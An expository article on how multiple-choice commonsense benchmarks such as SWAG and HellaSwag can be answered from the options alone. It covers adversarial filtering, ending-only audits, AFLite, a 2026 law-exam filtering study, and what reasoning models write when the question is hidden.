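In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues varied the number of SWAG questions used to fine-tune BERT-Large. With 64 training questions, BERT-Large beat the 59% accuracy that ESIM with ELMo had reached with all 73,000. It needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy, after which its accuracy levelled off.

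Sixty-four questions can't teach a model much about everyday life. Whatever BERT used at that point must have come almost entirely from pretraining, and from the questions it learned what to look for. It could have used knowledge of how events usually unfold or a sense of which endings sound like natural English, and the learning curve is compatible with both. The same curve for a BERT given only the endings would help to tell them apart, because it would show whether the fast early gains needed the context, but Zellers and colleagues plotted only the version given whole questions.

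Their other experiment tested whether the skill carried over to a different dataset. They trained BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, which combines video captions with how-to articles from WikiHow, then did the reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after training on the tested dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | HellaSwag | 34.6 | 46.7 |
| SWAG | HellaSwag, WikiHow part | 28 | 42.9 |
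| HellaSwag | SWAG | About 72 | 86.7 |
| HellaSwag | SWAG, film captions | 69 | Not stated |

A model that had learned general common sense from SWAG should have done better than 28% on WikiHow, where guessing gives 25%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that "learning general commonsense reasoning was hardly necessary to solve SWAG". They describe BERT as a "rapid surface learner" that learns the statistical quirks of whatever dataset it is trained on.

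The low scores partly reflect how hard HellaSwag is. It was filtered against BERT-Large itself, and even a model trained on HellaSwag got only 42.9% on the WikiHow part. WikiHow text is also unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on captions, since its endings are longer and give advice instead of describing what happens next. A person with common sense would handle the change easily, but the new format could cause a model to fail, as could having learned only surface patterns.

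The reverse transfer is harder to reconcile with the idea that BERT's success on SWAG depended on SWAG's own quirks. A model trained on HellaSwag, which has no endings from SWAG's LSTM, reached about three quarters of the above-chance accuracy that BERT reached after training on SWAG. It hadn't been trained on film captions either, yet it got 69% of the film-caption questions right. Quirks found only in the LSTM's text therefore can't account for most of BERT's SWAG score. The model may have applied common sense, or a more general ability to recognise awkward machine-written text. GPT writes better than the LSTM, so a model trained to spot GPT's endings should easily spot the LSTM's.

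Trichelair and colleagues read the gain from context as a sign of some understanding, a more favourable view of BERT than that of Zellers and colleagues. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Trichelair and colleagues were describing what the context added, and Zellers and colleagues what BERT mostly learned.

### The missing test for SWAG

No published study seems to have edited or swapped SWAG's contexts to see whether a model changes its answer. Trichelair and colleagues only removed the context from SWAG questions, but they did alter sentences in the Winograd Schema Challenge. They exchanged the two names in a sentence wherever this reversed the right answer, and the best version of GPT-2 they tested changed its choice in only 63% of cases. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) altered questions from three tests other than SWAG by adding, deleting,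 swapping or substituting words, and found that none of its five models answered the original and altered versions consistently.

An editing test for SWAG would give each question a new context that makes one of the distractors correct. For the pianist, the new context might be "A woman arrives late at the theatre and finds a seat. She", which would make "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" the best ending. A model that relied on the endings would still choose the ending about fingers on the keys. But the test needs a distractor that makes sense in some context, and no ordinary context would make "stirs the dough into a kite" correct. The questions that could be edited would mostly be those with the weakest cues, so the test would mostly leave out the questions where a model is most likely to rely on cues.

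The nearest existing experiment uses HellaSwag. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a type of question in which a small change to the context makes one of the original distractors correct and the original answer wrong. It tested Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open-weight models, without fine-tuning, and took as each model's answer the ending with the highest probability after adjusting for length. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions, accuracy on the original English questions rose from 66% to 72%, but accuracy on the edited contexts, where the usual ending no longer fits, stayed between 33% and 35%.

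Some of the edited questions have doubtful answer keys. In the paper's example, a woman has grabbed a barbell but changes her mind about lifting it, and the answer marked correct is that she "swings and lands in her arms". "Pulls the barbell forward" seems at least as good. But people scored 96% on the English part of the benchmark, which includes six other types of altered question, so bad answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the models' errors.

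Another type of question in the same benchmark seems to have introduced an artifact. Li and colleagues had a language model reword the context and the right ending but not the distractors, expecting this to make the questions harder. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 86% on the reworded questions and 72% on the originals, probably because only the right ending was now in a modern language model's polished style.

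When Li and colleagues gave the same model three worked examples and had it reason in writing before answering, its accuracy on the edited contexts rose from 34% to 58%. It could therefore use the context on many questions where comparing the probabilities of the endings had led to the wrong answer.

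## Filtering again with stronger models, from HellaSwag to 2026

Zellers and colleagues had planned to repeat SWAG's adversarial filtering as language models improved, and HellaSwag was their first repeat. It kept the basic procedure but changed the generator, the discriminator and much of the source text.

| | SWAG (2018) | HellaSwag (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | LSTM | GPT, fine-tuned on each source |
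| Discriminator | Four small models of style | BERT-Large |
| Sources | ActivityNet and film captions | ActivityNet captions and WikiHow articles |
| Distractors per context during filtering | 9 | 9 for captions, 5 for WikiHow |
| Questions | 113,557 | About 70,000 |

The WikiHow articles cover subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. Their contexts have up to three sentences and their endings have two. In one example from Zellers and colleagues, the context tells drivers to stop at a stop sign for about two seconds and to wait at a red light until it turns green. The right ending adds that they should stop before any white line in their lane. One distractor says to stop "for no more than two seconds, or until the light turns yellow". It is fluent and reuses words from the context, but anyone who has driven a car would reject it.

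GPT was worse at writing good long endings, so only five distractors per WikiHow context remained as candidates. The filter also varied BERT's learning rate at random from round to round, and switched between a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and one that doesn't. In some rounds BERT learned nothing and its accuracy stayed at 25%, so the filter replaced no distractors.

### Why the length of an ending matters

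Zellers and colleagues tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT-Large started with 70% to 90% accuracy in each case. Filtering reduced its accuracy to about 35% for one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three. A longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a mistake, so the discriminator has more evidence to use.

People benefit from the extra length too. Before anyone had checked the questions, people chose the right ending for 93.5% of the two-sentence WikiHow questions, whose endings averaged 41 word pieces, but only 60% of the ActivityNet questions, whose endings averaged 13. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences as a compromise. They called this length a "Goldilocks zone" because people notice the mistakes but BERT mostly fails to identify them.

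A simple model shows why such a zone could exist. Suppose a reader has a chance *e* of noticing a mistake at any given word. The chance of noticing at least one in an ending of *n* words is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of *e*, 5% for a person and 1% for a classifier.

| Words in the ending | Person notices a mistake (%) | Classifier notices a mistake (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
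| 13 | 49 | 12 | 37 |
| 41 | 88 | 34 | 54 |
| 200 | Nearly 100 | 87 | 13 |

The difference between people and the classifier is largest for endings of medium length, because neither has much to go on in very short endings and both succeed on very long ones. Real mistakes aren't spread this evenly, but the model suggests that the zone would nearly close if the classifier improved to an *e* of 4%. The difference at 41 words would fall from 54 points to 7.

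### How the human check changed the difficulty

After several rounds of checking by crowd workers, Zellers and colleagues kept the contexts for which workers were most likely to choose the real ending, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow. Each round also kept the distractors that workers found least plausible. BERT's accuracy roughly doubled on the ActivityNet questions. On the WikiHow questions, which people already found easy, its accuracy rose only from 41.1% to 45.0%, while human accuracy rose from 93.5% to 96.5%.

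Li and colleagues gave their annotators nearly the opposite rule for the Chinese questions in HellaSwag-Pro. Annotators had to check whether six candidate endings included one right answer and three distractors that agreed with common sense but didn't fit the context. They were told to prefer distractors that would need less editing to become correct. This rule should make it harder for a model that sees only the endings to pick the right one, but it makes more work for the annotators, who have to judge each ending both with and without the context.

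### The scores in 2019 and a forecast that failed

| Who or what answered | SWAG (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Five crowd workers, majority vote | 88 | 95.6 |

The new questions were easier for people and much harder for every model. BERT-Large still scored highest of the models, although the filter had targeted it. It got 49.7% on subjects that appeared in its training questions and 45.0% on subjects that didn't.

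Zellers and colleagues wanted to know how long filtered endings would stay hard, but they couldn't test future models. Instead, they filtered WikiHow endings with a weaker model, BERT-Base, which has about a third of BERT-Large's parameters, and tested BERT-Large on the result. BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with about 40% when it was also the filter. Filtering with the small models of style from SWAG barely lowered BERT-Large's accuracy.

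They concluded that a stronger model has an advantage over a weaker filter but that this "is not enough to solve the task". The same results also suggest that the filtering might not hold up against larger models. A model with three times as many parameters as the filter recovered more than 20 points of the accuracy that filtering had removed, and there was no sign that models would stop growing at that size.

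They also plotted the accuracy of known models against the computing time used to pretrain them and extended the line. It reached human accuracy at about 10⁹ hours, or more than 100,000 years, on a single fast graphics card of the time. They qualified this estimate with "unless algorithmic improvements are made", and the improvements came quickly. The leaderboard in *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) lists RoBERTa-Large, a model from 2019, at 81.7% and the paper's own model, Unicorn, at 93.9%. Unicorn had 11 billion parameters and was trained on six commonsense datasets, including HellaSwag.

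The human score of 95.6% comes from about 400 questions, so its standard error is about one point, and Unicorn's score was already close to that range. In October 2022, about three years after the benchmark's release, *Task Compass* (2022) reported human parity on the official leaderboard with a combination of three models.

Zellers and colleagues had recommended that, at that point, researchers build another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and discriminator available. Instead, researchers mostly kept using HellaSwag. It became part of Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, which thousands of people used to compare models. Many developers now report scores on HellaSwag's public validation set.

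### Larger models and the endings alone

A model that scores high on HellaSwag, as on SWAG, may not have used the context. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how well models of six sizes, up to DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters, could answer from the endings alone. They didn't fine-tune the models. Each model chose the ending it gave the highest average log-probability per word piece, first with the context and then without it. The last column shows the share recovered, the measure used above for SWAG.

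| Parameters | Ending-only accuracy (%) | Accuracy with context (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8 | 28.0 | 27 |
| 117 million | 29.2 | 33.5 | 49 |
| 417 million | 35.6 | 44.1 | 55 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2 | 56.7 | 57 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4 | 69.5 | 57 |
| 280 billion | 57.0 | 79.1 | 59 |

The endings are the same in every row. Using only these endings, the smallest model does little better than guessing, while Gopher is more than twice as accurate as guessing. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore warn that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better commonsense reasoning, and recommend looking at the difference between the two columns. That difference also grew, from 2.2 points to 22.1, so the larger models did get more out of the context.

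A share of about three fifths is lower than the four fifths for BERT on SWAG. Part of that improvement may come from the method, because the fine-tuned BERT had tens of thousands of examples to learn what a distractor looks like, and Gopher had none. That also makes Gopher's 57% striking, since it can't reflect quirks learned from HellaSwag's training questions. Gopher assigned higher probability to the human endings, as pieces of English, than to the ones GPT had written in 2019, as one would expect from a much better language model. The clue may be the grammar, the sense or the plausibility of the events.

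### The audit of 2025 and 2026

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest audit of HellaSwag in *What the HellaSwag?*, later revised as *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*. The revised version is the source of the error counts given above for HellaSwag's captions. The researchers removed the context from all 10,042 validation questions, keeping only the opening words of the final sentence where the captions had them, and compared each model's answers with and without the context. Eight of the ten models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and two had 32 billion. The researchers also tested the two larger models by showing them all four endings and asking for the number of the best one.

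On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of all questions.

| Model and method | Same answer | Right both times | Right only with context | Right only without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, by probability | 71 | 32 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, by probability | 69 | 43 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, by probability | 71 | 60 | 24 | 2 |
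| Qwen2.5 32B, written answer | 70 | 67 | 25 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, by probability | 74 | 64 | 23 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 50 | 45 | 41 | 5 |

With written answers, Qwen2.5 scored 92% with the context and 70% without it, so the endings alone gave it about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy. The SWAG papers don't report how many questions a model answers correctly both with and without the context. Qwen2.5 did so on 67 of the 70 questions it answered correctly without the context, so adding the context rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

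Chizhov and colleagues take the 68% to mean that the question text doesn't decide the answer in about two thirds of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure commonsense reasoning. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that uses the context to answer correctly will also keep its answer whenever it had already picked the right ending without the context. If Qwen2.5's written answers with and without the context were independent, accuracies of 92% and 70% would still make them agree about 65% of the time, and the observed figure is 70%. For Pythia, the same calculation gives 28%, but the observed figure is 71%, which does suggest that the context made little difference to its choices.

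The scoring method also affects how often a model keeps its answers. On the same questions, OLMo 2 kept 74% of its answers when scored by probability and 50% when it wrote them out. The average log-probability of an ending depends heavily on the ending's own words, whatever comes before them, so some of the stability comes from the scoring method.

Without the context, 18% of the questions were answered correctly by all ten models, and 50% by at least five. Ten models guessing at random would almost never all pick the right answer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18%.

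Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text, is a worry for a public benchmark this old. Chizhov and colleagues reject it as the main explanation for answers that stay the same without the context, because many of those answers were wrong. Pythia gave the same wrong answer with and without the context on 39% of all questions, and a memorised answer key would have produced right ones. In the revised audit, they also checked whether the questions with unchanged answers were closer to near-duplicates in HellaSwag's training set, and found no significant difference.

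The argument from wrong answers works well for Pythia but not for Qwen2.5, whose written answers were identically wrong on only 3% of questions. Gopher provides further evidence, since it reached 57% from the endings even though its developers had removed documents that overlapped substantially with the test sets.

Implausible distractors can give the answer away, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled at least one distractor as implausible in 85.1% of the HellaSwag questions. The rate was 67.8% for captions, which implies about 93% for WikiHow. But two people who labelled 100 of the questions agreed on whether there was an implausible distractor only 40% of the time, less than expected by chance given how often they used each label. Gemini agreed with one of them on 79% of the questions and with the other on 47%. Many HellaSwag distractors are plainly odd, but the exact figure depends on how odd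 an ending has to be to count as implausible.

### Deleting questions instead of replacing distractors

HellaSwag's filter needed a machine to write new distractors. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced with WinoGrande, works on any finished dataset because it only deletes. In the version that Le Bras and colleagues analysed, it has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a strong model on a small sample of the data, set that sample aside, and use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
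2. Train many simple linear classifiers on random parts of the data, and test each one on the items it didn't train on.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of those tests in which the classifiers labelled it correctly.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores and start again from step 2, until too few items exceed a set threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

AFLite, using embeddings from RoBERTa-Large, cut SNLI from about 550,000 items to 182,000, and the best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%.

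The strongest evidence that the deleted items had taught models to rely on shortcuts comes from HANS, a test with sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. On one of its three types, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 46.3% after training on the filtered third, and only 19.6% after training on a random third. The filtered data was therefore better for training, at least for avoiding this shortcut.

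As a test, though, the filtered data is open to one of Bowman and Dahl's objections. AFLite scores the whole item, including the premise, so it can remove examples that require the very skills the task is meant to measure.

Phang and colleagues examined how this filtering affects comparisons between models. They filtered the evaluation sets of four benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. Filtering with stronger models left questions that were harder for nearly all the models. After filtering with the strongest, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%.

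Filtering put the model used as the filter at the greatest disadvantage. No model rose in the ranking when the questions were filtered with its own pretrained version, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which were already at the bottom. The effect also appeared when people wrote questions to make a particular model fail. On the two rounds of Adversarial NLI written against RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, and most others scored at about chance.

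This is a serious objection to ranking models by their 2019 HellaSwag scores. BERT-Large came first, but its lead over GPT may understate how much better it was, because the filter had been keeping distractors that fooled BERT. The objection needs some qualification, since HellaSwag's filter replaced distractors while AFLite deletes questions, and several rounds of human checks came between HellaSwag's filter and its published scores.

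The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and chance decides the order. They propose using several models in the filter to spread the penalty across them, but expect that this would still leave too many questions on which human annotators disagree.

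The first version of the HellaSwag audit included a deletion of this kind. Chizhov and colleagues used labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove questions with bad grammar, senseless text or more than one good answer. They then removed questions whose endings differed too much in length, because models tended to choose longer endings. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the longest ending was correct, and 59% when it wasn't. Finally, they dropped every question that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without the context. The result, GoldenSwag, has 1,525 questions, or 15% of the original set.

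On GoldenSwag, the smaller models fell below 25% without the context. This is partly because the last selection step removed many of the questions those same models had got right. Testing whether the remaining questions can be answered without the context requires a model that wasn't used to choose them.

### A filtered exam and a stronger model

Ovcharov ran that test in 2026 on an exam for judges. Ukraine's judicial qualification commission publishes the questions it sets for candidates to the appeal courts, and 11,990 of these questions have four options and an official answer. People wrote all the options, so the wrong ones contain no patterns left by a language model.

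Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, acted as the filter. It saw the options of each question eight times, in random orders, with the question itself hidden. Ovcharov deleted every question that Haiku got right at least five times, which a guesser would manage for only 2.7% of questions:

Σ*ₖ* C(8, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ = 0.027, for *k* from 5 to 8

Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, whereas guessing would be expected to achieve this on about 0.2 questions. The clues were therefore concentrated in a minority of the questions, which is the best case for filtering. On the 8,128 questions left after the deletion, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, which is below chance.

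GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same questions in the same condition. It scored 95.8% on a sample of them when the question was visible.

On a sample of the deleted questions, eleven of the twelve other models in the first round of tests scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone, so the clues Haiku used were real, and the other models could largely use them too. But the stronger models could also use clues that Haiku couldn't.

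### Correcting for a model's favourite position

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2% on the filtered items without seeing the question. It answered A 92% of the time, and A happened to be correct for 29% of the items. Although the score is above chance by far more than sampling error, it is therefore not evidence that the model also found clues.

Ovcharov corrects for this by calculating what a model's habits would earn if it never read the options. Let *qⱼ* be the share of its answers that fall on position *j*, and *gⱼ* the share of right answers at that position. Then

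habit score = Σ*ⱼ* *qⱼ* × *gⱼ*

For Llama, with its shares rounded to two digits, this is

0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

The unrounded figure is 28.7%, which leaves an excess of half a point. Llama wasn't reading the options in any useful way.

| Model | Accuracy without the question (%) | Habit score (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
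| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Without the correction, Llama would rank above DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other models that Ovcharov tested had excesses of 1.6 points or less.

In a second check, which controls for position, Ovcharov took 400 of the questions and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content is right at position *j* exactly as often as it picks *j*, so its four accuracies must add up to 1, whatever its position preference. Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last position, and was right 12% of the time when the answer came first and 65% when it came last. Its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it was also using the content.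 GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, and its accuracies added up to 2.01.

The models may instead have memorized the exam, which has been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it, a task that knowledge of the law can't help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so some of the exam may have been in their training data. But they were no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options than the other questions. This doesn't rule out memorization, because a better control would be a strong model trained before the exam was published. The one early model Ovcharov tested, GPT-4o, is much weaker than the models it was meant to check.

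The study covers one exam and one filtering model, and Ovcharov presents it as a demonstration and not a law. Filtering with several models from different companies might hold up better, but it would remove more questions, and the next generation of models would still be untested. The BERT-Base experiment showed the same pattern seven years earlier, with machine-written distractors and a model only three times the size of the filter.

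Replacing the wrong options didn't produce a neutral test either. Ovcharov swapped them for right answers to other questions in the same field of law, so that every option was correct for some question. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would be right (100 − 16.8)/3, or 27.7%, of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance, so Ovcharov's claim that this strategy makes the new set just as exploitable is overstated. But accuracy that far below 25% shows that the options still carry information about the answer.

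### Options that only point into the question

One set of exam questions, LEXam, passed without any filtering. Its 1,655 four-option questions come from Swiss university law exams. Each lists several statements and then offers options such as "i and iii", none longer than 33 characters. GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with the question and 22.8% without it, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2% and 22.8%. With the statements hidden, "i and iii" is no more believable than "ii and iii", so the options give even a stronger model no clue to the answer.

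WinoGrande works in a similar way. Its questions ask which of two things in a sentence a blank refers to, such as the trophy or the suitcase, and neither is a better answer until one has read the sentence. When Chizhov and colleagues extended their audit to other commonsense benchmarks, in a comparison they call BenCheck, WinoGrande was the only one on which accuracy fell to chance without the question. Hoffmann and colleagues had found much the same with Gopher:

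| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Gopher without the question (%) | Gopher with the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 |

In PIQA, a model chooses which of two methods would accomplish an everyday task, while Social IQa's questions are about people's feelings and motives. PIQA's options describe whole procedures, and a bad procedure often looks bad whatever the task.

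WinoGrande has stayed at chance for models far larger than any available when Sakaguchi and colleagues built it. Its AFLite filtering may be part of the reason, but the format is the more likely explanation, because filters on other benchmarks stopped working against stronger models.

SWAG and HellaSwag can't easily adopt it because their endings have to describe events, and some events are more likely than others even without the context.

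## When choosing an answer without the question is reasoning

Options that describe events or objects also reveal something about the question they were written for. Suppose a quiz shows only four options: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Many people would guess that the question is about rotting or recycling, and choose the apple core. The actual question was "If you throw each one of these things away, which will decay fastest?" Someone who answers this way has worked out what the examiner probably asked and then used what they know about rubbish, rather than exploiting a quirk of the dataset.

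*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. Here the options are the observation and the missing question is the explanation. The study tested four open-weight models, including LLaMA-2 70B and Mixtral, on three benchmarks: HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions, such as the one about the apple core) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The models were given a few worked examples but no training on the benchmarks.

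In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models given only the options beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%. To check for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues gave the models the question with the right answer in all four positions, or with the options left blank. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none clearly did well. This check would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of the right answer but not its letter.

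The four models then did the task in two steps, first writing a question to fit the options and then answering it in a separate prompt. On ARC and MMLU, they scored about as well as when they chose directly from the options, and on HellaSwag three of the four scored higher. The two methods tended to succeed on the same questions, though their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the benchmark lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. The models therefore seem to have used the questions they wrote, although the random questions may also have misled them.

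Balepur and colleagues read some of the questions LLaMA-2 wrote for ARC. The model's question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of the 43 successful cases where the options could answer it, and in none of the failures. For the options aluminum, copper, plastic and water, the original question asked which was least likely to let electricity flow. LLaMA-2 got the subject right but asked the opposite question, which material was the best conductor, and chose copper.

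In another 100 cases, LLaMA-2's question matched the original 28 times, differed but could be answered 57 times, and had no answer among the options 15 times. A person who answered these questions with the help of Google would have been right every time in the matching cases and 29.3% of the time in the differing ones. That gives 0.28 + 0.57 × 0.293, or about 45% overall, most of it from the matching cases.

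HellaSwag looks different. Balepur and colleagues didn't read the contexts that models inferred for it, because its long contexts are hard to interpret, though they did train T5-Large, a much smaller model than LLaMA-2, on the options alone. It scored at about chance on ARC and 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above LLaMA-2. HellaSwag therefore has many regularities that a small model can learn from training examples. ARC may have fewer, but T5 also had less chance to find them, because ARC has only about 1,100 training questions and HellaSwag has about 40,000.

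### What reasoning models write without the question

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *reasoning trace* may show how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 fields. They had each model answer with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning, and instructed it to use "any strategy necessary".

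Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Longer reasoning made little difference to GPT-5 Mini's accuracy, and adding "I don't know" to the options lowered its ARC score only from 53% to 48%.

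On SuperGPQA, some models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. The gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first. The small gap without reasoning partly reflected poor use of the full input, as with the LSTM on SWAG.

One of the researchers sorted 180 ARC traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 by the strategy the model used. Half the traces came from right answers and half from wrong ones. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed 93% of the time.

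| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Living things need energy to survive, so that option is true |
| Eliminating options | Spiders eat insects, so an option in which they eat grass is wrong |
| Finding patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question must be about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |
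| Contradicting itself | No prediction is possible, but the model picks D |

Balepur and colleagues regard recalling facts, eliminating options, finding patterns and inferring the question as skills that a multiple-choice question may legitimately test, or as more advanced skills. On ARC, reasoning traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer as traces without one, but on MMLU shallow cues had no clear effect.

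The model inferred a question about as often when it failed as when it succeeded, but the inferred question matched the original much more often in successes. On ARC, it matched in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

These percentages also give the share of answers that were correct after a correct guess about the question. Since the ARC sample had equal numbers of successes and failures, and models inferred questions about equally often in both, the share is about 83/(83 + 9), or 90%. After a wrong guess, it was 17/(17 + 91), or 16%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. This would be expected if the models were answering the questions they had inferred, because a wrong question would lead them to a wrong option. But it would also be expected if a model first settled on an option and then made up a question to suit it.

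One trace shows how the strategies can overlap. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal, so either could be the odd one out. It chose trees on the grounds that an examiner was more likely to ask about renewable resources. That choice required the knowledge that trees are renewable, which the question also tests.

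In another case, the question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other things belonged in a kitchen. It was right, but for a reason unrelated to heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle and was wrong. Guides to writing exam questions recommend options with similar content for this reason. The change worked on this question, but Balepur and colleagues didn't test it on a whole benchmark.

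### Whether the traces show how the models chose

A reasoning trace can plausibly explain an answer without being its cause. Balepur and colleagues checked for this in three ways. The models mostly gave the same answers with reasoning as without it, and more than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked. They also altered the options of 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

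These results are all compatible with a model that chooses first and explains afterwards. If it gives the same answer without writing anything, the written reasoning may not have been needed to reach it. GPT-5 could also identify the chosen option from a made-up justification. The altered options are better evidence, but "banana" is easy to notice. The word combinations that distinguished SWAG's machine-written endings were much subtler, and a model could respond to them without being able to describe them. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the traces are faithful, and treat them as "soft evidence".

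They also read traces from the same items with the question restored. The models still recalled facts and eliminated options. They sometimes mentioned shallow cues too, but usually after they had solved the problem. This is reassuring about those models on those exams, as far as the traces can be trusted. We can infer little from it about BERT, which wrote no reasoning and could learn shortcuts from tens of thousands of SWAG questions.

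### Endings read separately and together

BERT also couldn't have worked out a missing SWAG context by comparing the endings, because it scored each one separately. If two endings have the scores *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, the ratio of their final probabilities is

p*ᵢ* / p*ⱼ* = exp(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)

The other two endings don't appear in this formula, so replacing them would leave the ratio unchanged. BERT could still infer a scene from a single ending, but that would hardly help, because each ending suggests a scene in which it makes sense. For example, "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" suggests a dance performance, where watching the dancers is sensible.

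A model that reads all four endings in one prompt can combine their hints. The pianist question is a good example because none of its wrong endings is obviously odd.

| Ending | What it suggests about the scene |
|---|---|
| sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll. | A woman or girl, and somewhere to sit |
| smiles with someone as the music plays. | Music |
| is in the crowd, watching the dancers. | A performance with an audience |
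| nervously sets her fingers on the keys. | A keyboard, and someone about to play it |

Together, these hints suggest a woman about to play the piano for an audience, which is close to the real context. The distractors contain them because SWAG's generator produced the distractors as continuations of that context. A reader who reconstructed the piano scene would choose the ending with the fingers on the keys. But the music, the crowd and the dancers would also fit a woman watching a dance show, and a reader who imagined that scene would choose the wrong ending.

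An idealised calculation shows how the two sources of information combine. Let *H*(*e* | *c*) be the probability that a person writes ending *e* after context *c*, and *G*(*e* | *c*) the probability that the generator does. If one ending is human, the other three are generated and each position is equally likely to be right, then

p(ending *i* is right) ∝ Σ*_c* p(*c*) × [Π*ⱼ* *G*(*eⱼ* | *c*)] × *H*(*eᵢ* | *c*) / *G*(*eᵢ* | *c*)

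The sum runs over all possible contexts. The product in square brackets is larger for contexts that fit all four endings, so reading the endings together helps a model identify the scene. The final ratio is how much more likely a person is than the generator to write ending *i* in that scene. A model that reads endings separately can use only a version of this ratio averaged over contexts. The calculation ignores SWAG's filtering and human checks, but it shows that a model can both infer the scene and recognise machine-written text, because knowing the scene makes it easier to judge which ending a person would have written.

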